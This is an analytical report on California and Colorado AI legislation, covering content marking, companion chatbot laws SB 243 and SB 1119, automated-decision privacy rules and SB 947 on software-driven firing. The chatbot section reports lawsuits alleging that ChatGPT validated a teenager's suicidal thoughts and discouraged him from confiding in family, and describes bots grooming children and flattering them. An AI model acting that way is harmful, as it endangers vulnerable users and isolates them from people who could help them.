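Legislators added the postponement to AB 853 on 5 September 2025. According to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025), they chose 2 August 2026 to match the EU AI Act, which also requires providers to mark AI-generated content. A common date would let a company serving both markets build one system and launch it once. But the postponement also left California without a marking requirement for seven more months.

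The EU and California deadlines matched only in part. The EU's July 2026 amendment gave some providers until December 2026, while California kept its August date. The extension probably did little for a large provider serving both places, since its marks had to work for Californians by August anyway. Smaller providers, which California did not yet cover, could use the extra time until SB 1000 brought them under California's rules in September.

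A legislature can match its start date to another's, but the other can still move. Agreement on technical rules is likely to last longer and save more, because a company can use the same format in California and the EU even if the deadlines differ. Senator Josh Becker also worked with European officials on this, with more substantial results. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from his office, quotes the three academics who chaired the group that drafted the marking rules in the EU's code of practice, which guides companies on meeting the AI Act's labelling duties. They said the California law "played an instrumental role" in helping them define and negotiate those rules, and that the two sets of rules were aligned.

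The chairs were in a position to know, but they were speaking in a press release from the law's author and named no rule that came from California. Becker went too far when he told a television station that marking "is now a global standard really because of my bill". The AI Act, which has its own marking duty, came into force in August 2024, the month before Newsom signed SB 942. California may have influenced how European companies mark content, but the EU had already decided that they must. International rules have since influenced California too, as Becker presented SB 1000 partly as a way to bring the state into line with them.

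### Evidence since August 2026

There is very little evidence about whether companies are complying. *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (Piedmont Exedra, 2026) reports that Meta and Google did not reply when a reporter asked them on 3 August, the day after the deadline, whether they were. Their silence is almost no evidence about whether their products comply.

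Outsiders could test compliance fairly cheaply by making pictures with each service, checking them in the service's own tool, posting them on the main platforms, then downloading them and checking again. Repeating the test after 1 January would show whether the platform duties had made a difference. Becker cited no such test in his reasons for SB 1000.

Even full compliance would help with only some of the harms legislators had in mind. The committee's examples include a fake recording of a candidate that spread days before Slovakia's 2023 election. A journalist could check a recording like that if its maker had used a compliant service and the mark had survived. Another example is a scam in Hong Kong, where a multinational company lost $25.6 million after an employee joined a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake. A person on a live call has no file to check. When students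 pass around fake nude pictures of a classmate, a mark proving that the pictures are fake does not undo the humiliation.

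## California's companion chatbot laws

Companion chatbots are AI systems built for ongoing social conversation, and many users treat them as friends, partners or confidants. California passed two laws on them in eleven months. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as TechInformed reported. On 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, a much longer law on children's use of the same products. Operators' first reports to the state under SB 243 are not due until July 2027.

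The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines companion chatbots as systems that respond like a person, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer service bots, many smart speakers, and video game characters that talk only about the game. General-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also meet the definition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300* (2026).

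### Two bills in 2025

Senator Steve Padilla wrote SB 243, which requires companion chatbot operators to have certain safeguards. At the same time, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promoted a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred operators from offering anyone under 18 a chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm, holding sexual conversations or flattering the child at the expense of the truth.

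Earlier versions of SB 243 were stronger than the law Newsom signed. In July 2025 the bill still required regular outside audits with published summaries, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*. Legislators cut the audits on 4 September, and three days later the advocacy group Tech Oversight California withdrew its support. Its director, Haworth (2025), also objected in *SB 243 Remove Support* that the main duties covered only children whose age the operator actually knew, that games and smart speakers were exempt, and that reports would not start until July 2027. Meanwhile, CalMatters (2025) reported that the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, had switched from opposing the bill to supporting it.

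Newsom vetoed AB 1064 the same month he signed SB 243. In his veto message, printed in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), he objected that the bill might amount to a total ban on chatbots for minors. Opponents had explained that a chatbot's ordinary advice on healthy eating could encourage a child's eating disorder without the operator knowing the child had one. An operator that cannot rule out such answers can comply only by excluding everyone under 18. Newsom thought teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely, and promised to work with legislators on "a bill next year" that would build on SB 243. Days later, Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that nobody knew what changes would satisfy him.

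### The deaths and lawsuits behind SB 1119

Several families have sued chatbot companies over the suicides of their children. Juliana Peralta, 13, of Colorado and Sewell Setzer III, 14, of Florida had both formed attachments to characters on Character.AI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts for months and discouraged him from turning to his family. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot companies about reports of bots grooming children and encouraging eating disorders. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) collects these cases and reports that roughly half of teenagers use companion chatbots, 11 percent of them daily.

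The cases of Juliana Peralta, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine are good evidence that chatbots can be dangerous to some children. But all three died before SB 243 applied, so their cases don't show that the law had failed.

The veto added political pressure. Child safety groups were already lobbying Newsom in December, according to Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Faces Pressure Campaign Over AI Chatbots’ Child Safety* (2025), and Bauer-Kahan planned to bring her bill back. Early in 2026 AB 1064's sponsor, Common Sense Media, joined OpenAI, the company the Raines were suing, in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. Other advocates wanted the legislature to act instead, and the two organisations dropped the measure. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks then built on the measure's framework in SB 1119, which passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the Office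 of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*.

### What SB 1119 adds

Legislators named SB 1119 Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. The table compares SB 243 with the signed text of SB 1119, which CalMatters (2026) publishes.

| Matter | SB 243, from 1 January 2026 | SB 1119, from 1 July 2027 unless stated |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Extra duties only for users the operator knows are minors | Operator must determine users' ages or give everyone the child protections |
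| Notices and breaks | Tell minors they are talking to AI; remind them every three hours to take a break | Repeat the AI notice during long sessions; by default, limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day |
| Suicide and self-harm | Published protocol and crisis referrals for users of all ages | For a child in imminent danger, also alert a linked parent or connect the child to a helpline |
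| Harmful content | Reasonable measures against sexual images and against urging minors into sexual conduct | Reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour |
| Risk assessment | None | Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Parental controls | None | Parents can change time limits, memory and notification settings, and block access for under-16s |
| Independent audit | None | First audit of existing chatbots by 1 January 2029, then every two years; operators with under $500 million in revenue exempt until 2032 |
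| Reports | Yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from 1 July 2027 | Audit summaries to the attorney general and the public |
| Lawsuits | Anyone injured can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Harmed children can claim actual damages; public prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per child |

The 14 kinds of behaviour include expressing romantic interest, excessive flattery and discouraging a child from confiding in adults. The list is longer than AB 1064's, but the test is easier to meet. An operator has to take reasonable measures against each behaviour, whereas AB 1064 would have required it to show that its chatbot was not foreseeably capable of them. It can therefore keep serving children without guaranteeing that the chatbot never behaves in these ways. This probably explains why Newsom signed the bill and OpenAI supported it, both of which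 Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Lecher also wrote that operators will have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm, but the law lets them offer a direct connection to a helpline instead. An operator must tell a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

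Children could already sue under SB 243. SB 1119 lets them sue over many more failures, but without SB 243's $1,000 minimum in damages. A child who claims emotional harm must also show serious distress. Legislators removed punitive damages from the bill before the final vote.

Legislators also appear to have made a drafting mistake. On 17 August 2026, two weeks before the final vote (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026), and after TechNet had complained that the two laws overlapped, they amended the bill to delete SB 243's duties towards known minors. The signed text postpones the replacement duties until July 2027 but not the deletion, which would therefore take effect on 1 January. If so, for six months neither law would require operators to remind children to take breaks or to guard against sending them sexual images, though the suicide protocol would still apply.

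A court might read the text differently, and few operators are likely to remove reminders that they would have to rebuild by July. Still, the second law may briefly weaken the protections for children that it was meant to strengthen. Legislators could fix this with an urgency bill when they return in January.

### What operators have to redo

An operator that complied with SB 243 can keep most of that work under SB 1119. It still needs its suicide protocol and yearly report, and it can easily adapt a break reminder to a time limit. SB 1119's larger costs come from new work, such as checking ages, linking parents' accounts, assessing risks and paying auditors. The American Innovators Network, which opposed an earlier version, said the costs would fall disproportionately on startups. The audit exemption until 2032 partly addresses that complaint.

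Legislators tried to avoid duplicate work. One risk assessment can cover several similar chatbots, and an assessment or audit done under another law counts if its scope is similar enough. Legislators also wrote two versions of the audit section. The version without its own rules on auditors' independence applies if AB 1405, the state's new law on AI auditors, takes effect by 1 January 2027, so operators should face only one set of rules for auditors.

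The attorney general also has fewer duties than in earlier drafts, which would have required regulations on audits and a yearly public report. The remaining duty is to set up a public system for complaints about chatbots by 2028.

### What operators changed under SB 243

The committee's July 2026 analysis of SB 1119 lists safety measures that companies had introduced. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT on 2 September 2025, and Meta announced its own on 17 October. Character.AI announced on 29 October that it would bar users under 18. The committee attributed these changes to lawsuits and growing concern about children and did not mention SB 243 as a cause.

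All three announcements came before SB 243 took effect. Meta and Character.AI made theirs within three weeks of its signing, so they may have been preparing for it. But Character.AI went much further than the law required, since SB 243 allows children to use companion chatbots. Fear of further lawsuits better explains its decision.

Legislators could have gathered better evidence by comparing the details of suicide protocols that SB 243 required operators to publish from January 2026. The committee discussed none of these protocols in its July analysis of SB 300, a bill to strengthen the law. Testers posing as 13-year-olds could also have sent chatbots the same messages before and after the law took effect. No one seems to have published such a test, and it is too late to run the first half. Researchers could still make a similar comparison around July 2027, but operators update their models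 so often that it would be hard to isolate the law's effect.

### A planned step or a correction

Newsom planned the second law in the sense that he promised it before the first one applied. Padilla has called SB 243 "a critical first step" and, in a statement from his office, "only the beginning of our efforts", but he made both remarks while promoting the next bill. SB 243 once included audits, so legislators evidently did not mean at that point to leave them for later.

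SB 1119 was a partial correction, judged roughly by Haworth's four objections. It restored the audits and replaced the test of whether an operator knew a child's age. It kept SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so the exemptions for games and smart speakers remain, and it did not change the date of the first reports. Legislators were reopening a negotiation by reversing some of the concessions they had made in September 2025, and they did not need to learn anything about how SB 243 worked to do so.

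### Could legislators have waited for evidence?

The argument for waiting was clearest in the debate over Padilla's SB 300, which would have removed the words "reasonable measures" from SB 243's rule on sexual content and extended the rule beyond images. The Senate passed the bill 38–0 on 26 January 2026, less than four weeks after SB 243 took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Senate Approves Limits on AI-Generated Sexual Content* (2026).

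TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer and Communications Industry Association objected that nobody had yet seen how SB 243 worked in practice. They also warned that, without the words "reasonable measures", a careful company could be liable for a single bad output. The committee replied that if so, this "raises significant questions about the safety of these products for minors". That is a fair point about the products, but it does not address the complaint that careful and careless companies would face the same liability.

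The trade groups were right that evidence was lacking, but some gaps in SB 243 can be identified without it. The law's rule on sexual material covers only images and direct encouragement of sexual conduct, so a chatbot could write a sexual story for a 12-year-old without breaking it. Years of enforcement would not close that gap, nor would they stop an operator from avoiding the rule by not finding out its users' ages. The Computer and Communications Industry Association had accepted SB 243 only after legislators narrowed it, and waiting would have kept that version in place.

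Gaps in a law are easier to see than to fill well. Legislators chose limits of one hour per session and two hours a day without knowing whether SB 243's three-hour reminder had changed anyone's behaviour. They also extended the AI notices, although research the committee quoted found that users who know a chatbot is not a person still respond to it emotionally. A year of usage data from a few operators would have helped with both choices.

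Waiting for the reports required by SB 243 would have delayed new protections for children by ten months and taught legislators little about children. In July 2027, operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued in 2026 and describe their protocols. The reports will not separate children from adults or show what happened after a referral, and a rise in referrals could mean more distress or better detection. An earlier version of SB 243 would also have required counts of expressions of suicidal thinking, including those the chatbot prompted, which would have been far more useful for judging the product.

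SB 1119 may leave the next legislature with the same problem. Earlier drafts would have given researchers access to anonymised audit data. Under the final text, the attorney general receives summaries and can request a full audit report only for cause, and the public sees a high-level summary.

Legislators moved SB 300 to the inactive file on 30 August 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 300*, 2026), and it went no further. The next day, the Assembly passed SB 1119, which deletes the clause that SB 300 would have rewritten.

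### The children's design code

On the day he signed SB 1119, Newsom also signed AB 2246, which replaces California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022. Litigation had held up the 2022 act. According to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 2246* (2026), the new law repeats much of the old one but omits or rewrites the parts that a federal appeals court blocked or invalidated in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. Legislators therefore had court rulings on the 2022 act to work from, which they lacked for chatbots. Dinzeo's *California passes slate of bills advancing child online-safety push* (2026) observes that legislators were using lessons from years of litigation, and AB 2246 is the plainest example. Businesses that prepared for the surviving parts of the old code can reuse much of that work. They must also take reasonable steps against four kinds of harm to children. CalMatters (2026)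 lists these harms in nearly the same words as those in SB 1119, so a chatbot operator can plan for both laws together.

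## California's privacy law and its rules on automated decisions at work

The California Consumer Privacy Act is the state's longest-running example of adding new rules to earlier ones. This general law on personal data lets people see what a company holds about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. Legislators passed it in 2018, it took effect in January 2020, and voters rewrote it that November. The legislature and two regulators have kept changing it since. The newest rules under it cover software that makes decisions about people. Their main duties did not yet apply to anyone in September 2026, when Newsom signed a separate law on using similar software to fire and discipline employees.

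### An act rewritten in its first year

In September 2019, before the 2018 act took effect, Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer who had campaigned for it, announced a ballot measure to rewrite it. The attorney general could not enforce the act until July 2020 and finished the regulations under it in August. In November voters approved the measure, Proposition 24, which added rights and created the California Privacy Protection Agency to write and enforce the rules.

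Voters had a little evidence by then. For *California Consumer Privacy Act: Are Consumers' Digital Rights Protected?* (2020), Consumer Reports had 543 Californians ask 214 data brokers, companies that trade in personal data, to stop selling their information. On 42.5 percent of the brokers' sites, at least one of three testers could not find the opt-out link that the act required. Compliance was poor, but the testers worked in May and June, before the attorney general could penalise anyone. Their results therefore supported enforcing the existing act as much as replacing it.

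Proposition 24 gave the new agency until 1 July 2022 to finish its regulations, a year before it could enforce them. The agency finished the first set on 29 March 2023, nearly nine months late, and had not yet formally proposed any on automated decisions. The California Chamber of Commerce sued. On 30 June 2023, the day before enforcement was due to start, a Sacramento judge postponed it until March 2024 so that businesses would have a full year with the final text. An appeal court reversed that decision on 9 February 2024, so businesses that had planned around the judge's date lost the last seven weeks of that year.

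Meanwhile the act kept changing. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) lists amendments that took effect in January 2025, while the agency was working on its rules for automated decisions. One added data from people's nervous systems to the act's list of sensitive information. The agency concluded that none of the amendments affected the substance of its draft. In 2026 legislators passed SB 923, which WilmerHale reports will let people delete data that a company obtained about them from others, as well as data it collected from them directly. An online-only company that takes privacy requests by email will also have to offer something like a web form.

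The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), which came out eight days after the September 2026 signing deadline, would amend the rules on opt-out signals, the browser settings that tell every site a person visits not to sell their data. Francis and Gluck (2025), in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*, count several earlier rounds of rulemaking by the attorney general and the agency. Most of the recent changes add to what companies have already built, so each round probably requires little rework, but the rules have never stayed the same for long.

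### The regulations on automated decisions

Proposition 24 told the California Privacy Protection Agency to write rules letting people opt out of automated decisions and find out how a company made them. The agency formally proposed these rules in November 2024, along with rules on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. It extended the comment period because of the Los Angeles wildfires, cut the draft back in May 2025 and adopted it in July. According to the agency, the state office that reviews regulations approved the package on 22 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The main duties for companies that use automated decision technology start on 1 January 2027, more than six years after the vote. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes that day as the real start of compliance in this area, partly because Colorado's law on similar decisions starts then too.

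The California Privacy Protection Agency defines automated decisionmaking technology as any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decisionmaking. The duties apply when a company uses it for a significant decision, such as hiring or firing someone or refusing a loan. Software does not count as replacing a person if someone who knows how to interpret its output reviews that output along with other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently.

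A company that uses the technology for a significant decision must tell people beforehand what the software is for and how it works. It must let them opt out or, in many cases, appeal to a person who can reverse the result. If someone asks afterwards, it must explain how the software reached its output and how the company used that output. It must also assess the risks to people's privacy, by the end of 2027 for uses already under way.

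### A cost estimate that fell by half

In August 2024 the California Department of Finance (2024) published an estimate that the whole package would cost 52,326 businesses $3.5 billion in the first year and about $1 billion a year after that. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that the ten-year cost estimate fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion once the agency narrowed its draft. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the agency's director, Tom Kemp, also attributed the drop to the final changes.

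The agency's draft covered software that substantially *facilitated* a human decision, but the final version covers only software that replaces one. The agency also dropped a requirement to assess the risks of profiling people for targeted advertising, and it spread the first cybersecurity audits over several years, up to April 2030. Companies that had started preparing for the draft may have wasted some effort, but nobody had to comply with it.

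The estimates give a reasonable idea of how much the agency cut, but they are a poor guide to what companies will spend. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, the official form for the final rules, lists an ongoing cost of $20,431 a year for the typical business. For 52,326 businesses, that is nearly $1.1 billion a year, which over ten years would be more than twice the form's ten-year total of $4.8 billion. Even at the lower figure for small businesses, $16,377, the ten-year cost would exceed the form's total. The $1.1 billion figure is close to the annual cost estimated in 2024, so the agency may have kept the cost per business from its broader draft.

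The benefit estimate is even harder to believe. The form puts benefits at $282 billion over ten years, but the part it quantifies is a reduction in cybercrime, which has little to do with automated decisions. It also estimates only $186 billion for a stricter alternative that covers more companies, without explaining why auditing more companies would prevent less crime. These figures provide no usable estimate of either the costs or the benefits of the rules on automated decisions alone.

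### The veto and the signature

SB 7, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have regulated automated decision systems at work. It passed the Senate by 28 votes to 9 and the Assembly by 45 to 17 in September 2025, and Newsom vetoed it on 13 October. He gave three reasons in his veto message, printed in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025): the bill required notices from any business using even harmless tools, it restricted useful practices such as rewarding employees based on customer ratings, and he wanted to see first how well the privacy agency's rules worked.

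The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) thanked him and said business leaders were ready to work on a "thoughtful, targeted approach". Separate regulations from the state's civil rights regulators had taken effect on 1 October, twelve days before the veto. They prohibit employers from using automated systems to discriminate against applicants and employees, according to Ogletree, an employment law firm.

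The third reason, taken literally, would have ruled out a new law for years. The privacy agency's main duties would not apply until January 2027, and learning anything from them would take at least some months more. But McNerney introduced a new version, SB 947, on 2 February 2026, which Crowell & Moring (2026) describe as an answer to the veto letter. Newsom signed it on 30 September, three months before the duties he had wanted to assess were due to apply.

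The table compares SB 7 as the legislature passed it with the signed text of SB 947, which is in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

| Matter | SB 7, vetoed in October 2025 | SB 947, signed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | To workers 30 days ahead, for most decisions about their jobs; also to job applicants | None |
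| Customer ratings | Could not be the only or main input | No limit |
| Firing or discipline by software alone | Banned | Banned |
| Firing or discipline mainly by software | A person reviews the output and other relevant information | A person must corroborate the output, or the employer cannot use it |
| Notice after the decision | Required | Required, and must say that a person corroborated the output |
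| Access to the worker's own data | Copy of the last 12 months | Description of the data used |
| Penalty | $500 | $500 per violation |
| First duties apply | 2026 | 1 July 2027 |

SB 947 was the narrower bill Newsom had asked for. It removed almost everything he had called unfocused or too broad, and kept the ban on firing by software alone. But he still had no evidence of whether the privacy agency's duties on automated firing worked, because no employer could yet have violated them.

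The legislature seems not to have treated this as an obstacle. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), a June analysis, reprints the veto message to show how the new bill responded to it, but leaves out the paragraph on waiting for the regulations. The business groups whose letter it quotes objected to the bill's content and did not raise the point either.

By September, concern about AI and jobs had probably done more to change Newsom's mind than anything he had learned about the regulations. In May, he had issued an executive order on preparing workers and businesses for disruption by AI. He signed SB 947 alongside three other laws on AI and surveillance at work, and the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presents them as one package of protections. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to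 protect workers from AI risks* (2026) explains that one of the three, SB 951, requires employers to add information about AI to the advance notice of a mass layoff if automation substantially caused it. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, said workers had demanded that the state lead on regulating AI in their workplaces.

The governor could have justified signing SB 947 early without any evidence from the regulations. They allow a company to fire somebody by software alone, as long as it gives notice and offers an appeal. Anyone who thinks a person should be involved before the firing can object to that rule as written, and a year of data on appeals would not change the objection. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, note that no other US state bans firing or discipline by software alone. The data would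 have helped show how many people are fired this way and how often an appeal corrects a mistake. Without it, nobody knows how large a problem SB 947 solves.

### The coordination clause

An employer that complies with SB 947's notice requirements does not have to comply with substantially similar notice requirements about automated employment decisions in any other state law. The next section makes an exception for businesses subject to the privacy act, which must still follow the privacy agency's regulations on automated decisions. SB 7 had contained nearly the same two provisions.

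The exception removes most of the clause's current value, because California's main notice requirement of this kind comes from the privacy agency. Legislators may have had little choice. Proposition 24 allows them to amend the privacy act only in ways that further its purposes, and a law excusing employers from rules the voters had ordered would have risked a lawsuit. The clause is more useful for future laws. Another 2026 bill, AB 1898, would have required employers to tell employees when a workplace AI tool helped make decisions about them. It died in committee, but if a similar bill passes, employers may be able to rely on the notices they already send.

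The clause covers notices but not definitions. SB 947 applies to software that assists or replaces human judgment, while the privacy regulations apply only to software that replaces it. An employer therefore has to classify each tool under each law, though it needs only one inventory of its tools. Ogletree had warned about mismatched definitions in SB 7, and SB 947 kept that bill's definition.

### One employer's notices

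Suppose a private warehouse company, big enough for the privacy act to cover it, uses software that scores its packers on speed and attendance and fires those with the lowest scores.

In April 2027, SB 947 does not yet apply. Under the privacy regulations, the company must have told the packers what the software decides, how it works and what rights they have. It must let them opt out or appeal to a person who can reverse the firing. A packer who loses her job can ask how the software reached its result. If the company meets these requirements, the privacy regulations let it fire her without anyone reviewing her case first.

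In August 2027 the same firing is illegal. Somebody must first corroborate the score, using the data behind it or other evidence such as a manager's evaluation or the packer's own work. If that person cannot corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the company may not use it to fire her. If the firing goes ahead, the company must give her a separate written notice at the moment it tells her. The notice has to say that:

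- the company relied primarily on software
- a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the software's output
- she can contact a named person or office about the decision and ask for a description of her data
- the company may not retaliate against her for using these rights

Whether the company also owes her the privacy agency's notice depends on the role of the person who corroborated the score. If a manager understood the score, weighed it against her other records and could have kept her on, the software did not replace a human decision, so the privacy regulations do not apply to the firing and SB 947's notice is enough. If the manager only checked that the score matched the data and had no power to overrule it, the company may have met the wording of SB 947, but the privacy regulations still apply. It must then give her one notice before using the software and another at the firing,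 and be ready to answer requests about how the software works and about her data.

So the exception in the coordination clause mostly affects companies whose human review is weak, which is a sensible result whether or not legislators planned it. It also gives companies a reason to make their review meaningful, since doing so relieves them of a set of duties, though only for firing and discipline. If the same software assigns shifts with nobody checking, the company must still give the privacy notice for those assignments, which SB 947 does not cover.

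The compliance spending most likely to be wasted is on an appeal process for firings that no person had reviewed. A company that builds one for January 2027 can use it as built for only six months. It can probably move the same staff to reviewing cases before the firing, so it would mainly lose what it spent on procedures, training and notices that it has to redo. A company that waited until September 2026 to design its process could have built one for both laws.

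The privacy act does not cover county governments or small private firms below its thresholds, so they owe only the notice required by SB 947, which covers employers of every size. A unionised employer may not owe any notice under SB 947 if the union contract explicitly waives the law and protects employees from management by algorithm. The privacy regulations protect independent contractors if the company is large enough, but SB 947 does not. An app company can therefore still close a contract driver's account with no person involved if it gives the required notice and appeal.

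### Costs to the state

California estimated what both bills would cost the government. For SB 7, the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment laws, expected to spend at least $603,000 in the first year and $570,000 a year afterwards. This estimate assumed no more than a few dozen complaints a year, which legislative staff thought was probably too low for a state with nearly 17 million wage earners. As an example of the bill's cost to the state as an employer, staff calculated that if ten agencies each hired two people to comply, the total would be $3 million a year.

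The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) reports that the Senate Appropriations Committee expected the bill to have administrative costs in the millions of dollars a year. The Appropriations Committee relied on similar bills because the department responsible had not yet made its own estimate. The estimate was for a broader version of the bill than the one that became law. The final text also says that the Labor Commissioner *may* enforce the law, where earlier versions required her to, so her office can limit its enforcement if it receives more complaints than its staff can handle.

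Neither bill came with an official estimate of costs to private employers. California requires agencies to produce one when they propose regulations with an impact above $50 million, so the privacy agency's rules have an estimate, though a doubtful one. The legislature can impose similar duties by statute without an estimate. That makes it hard to judge whether adding SB 947 to the regulations cost employers a lot or a little.

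### What unions and business groups argued

The union federation, which sponsored both bills, argued that employers were letting software make decisions about people's livelihoods without oversight. It cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a résumé-writing company, in which 60 percent of managers used AI for important decisions about workers. A fifth of those managers, or about 12 percent of the total, let it make final decisions with no human input. These decisions included raises as well as firings, so at most about 12 percent let software fire people on its own.

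The final law addresses only some of the cases McNerney offered as examples. A California software developer lost his job because of an error in his employer's system, which locked him out of his office and computer with no person involved. He missed three weeks of work without pay before the company corrected the mistake. SB 947 is aimed at this kind of case. But McNerney also cited nurses whose pay was set by a gig-work app's algorithm, and an Uber Eats driver whom the company suspended after its ethnically biased facial recognition software misjudged him. The final law does not regulate pay, and it protects only employees, which excludes most people who work through apps. The unions also pointed to Amazon warehouses where speed quotas led workers to skip bathroom breaks. SB 947 does not limit quotas, though a 2021 California law does.

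Business groups argued that the bill covered companies of every size and even low-risk software, that small mistakes would lead to costly lawsuits, and that employers would become wary of tools that could reduce bias in human decisions. They also complained that SB 947 undid concessions legislators had made on SB 7. They were right in early June 2026, when the bill again included a ban on predicting workers' behaviour, a right for workers to sue and a penalty for each violation, all of which legislators had removed from SB 7. Of these, only the penalty for each violation remained when Newsom signed the bill.

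The complaint about low-risk software is weaker against the signed text, since the notice and review duties now apply only to firing and discipline. The fear of lawsuits is weaker too, because workers cannot sue under the law themselves, although public prosecutors can. The Chamber later objected, in a statement WilmerHale quotes, that the bill had "overly broad definitions or undefined standards". This objection has some force, because SB 947 does not define what it means to rely "primarily" on software, and nearly all of its duties depend on that word. An employer that fires someone after looking at both a score and a manager's report has to guess whether it relied primarily on the score. If the case reaches a hearing, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. Many employers will probably send the notice whenever a score played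 any part. That takes little effort, but the notice says the company relied primarily on software, which is awkward if it did not.

*Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), by the law firm CDF Labor Law, advises employers to list every tool that scores, ranks or schedules people, document human review, draft the notices and check their contracts with software vendors. Most of that work also helps employers comply with the privacy regulations and the civil rights rules, so those who do it should have little to redo in July.

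The privacy regulations will apply to automated firings from January 2027, and SB 947 will apply from July 2027. If the privacy agency asked large employers how many people they fired using software alone between those dates, and how many of them won an appeal, it could supply some of the evidence that Newsom wanted in 2025. The agency would have to ask quickly, because such firings will be illegal from July and employers will then have good reason not to count them.

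## Colorado's AI Act, replaced before it applied

Colorado's rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's, but they replace an older law instead of adding to one. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it in 2025 and enacted a narrower one in May 2026, 47 days before companies were due to comply with the original.

### From one act to the next

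The legal blog Byte Back (2026) describes Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, as the country's first comprehensive state AI law. The act targeted algorithmic discrimination, the use of AI in ways that unlawfully disadvantage people because of race, age, disability or another protected trait. It put duties on developers, who make AI systems, and on deployers, who use them for important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home.

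The House passed the act by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024 and sent legislators a letter about his doubts. The Colorado Sun (2024) quotes his worry that a "patchwork" of state rules could hold back innovation. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported that he also hoped industry and others would use the time before the act applied to "fine tune the provisions". The duties were due to start on 1 February 2026, so companies had about 20 months to prepare, knowing that the governor wanted the text changed.

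In spring 2025 the act's Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, introduced a bill to amend it. That May he asked a committee to kill the bill because the two sides could not agree. Another attempt failed in a special session that August, and legislators changed only the start date, to 30 June 2026. Early in 2026 a state working group proposed a full replacement. According to Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, the proposal focuses on transparency, record-keeping and consumer rights.

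In April 2026 xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, challenged the 2024 act in federal court, and the US Justice Department intervened against the state. Accounts of what stopped enforcement differ. Scace (2026) writes in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that the court issued a temporary restraining order on 27 April. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says Attorney General Phil Weiser committed not to enforce the act that summer. Under either account, companies could plan on the act not being enforced that summer.

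The legislature passed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 12 May, and Polis signed it two days later, according to Digital Policy Alert. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that the bill had broad support from both parties.

The signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* repeals the 2024 act only from 1 January 2027. Read literally, this means the 2024 duties began on 30 June 2026 and were law for six months, though nobody enforced them. Zweifel-Keegan calls the 2024 act "never implemented", which is right in practice. But a company that ignored it that summer was relying on the halt in enforcement, because the legislature had not yet removed the duties.

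### The two acts, duty by duty

The table compares the new act with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). The last column is a judgement based on the wording of the two laws.

| Matter | 2024 act | 2026 act | Use of work done early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Developers and deployers had to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination | No such duty; older discrimination laws still apply | Bias tests may help to prevent or defend a discrimination claim |
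| Risk programme | Deployers needed a written programme and had to update it regularly | None | No use under Colorado law |
| Impact assessment | At deployment, every year, and after major changes | None | No use under Colorado law |
| Developer's documents | Uses, limits, training data, bias testing; a public summary; reports of discrimination | Uses, limits, training data, instructions for human review; notice of updates | Most documents carry over |
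| Notice before a decision | Purpose of the system, plain description, contact details | A prominent public notice is enough | Usable, and more than the new act requires |
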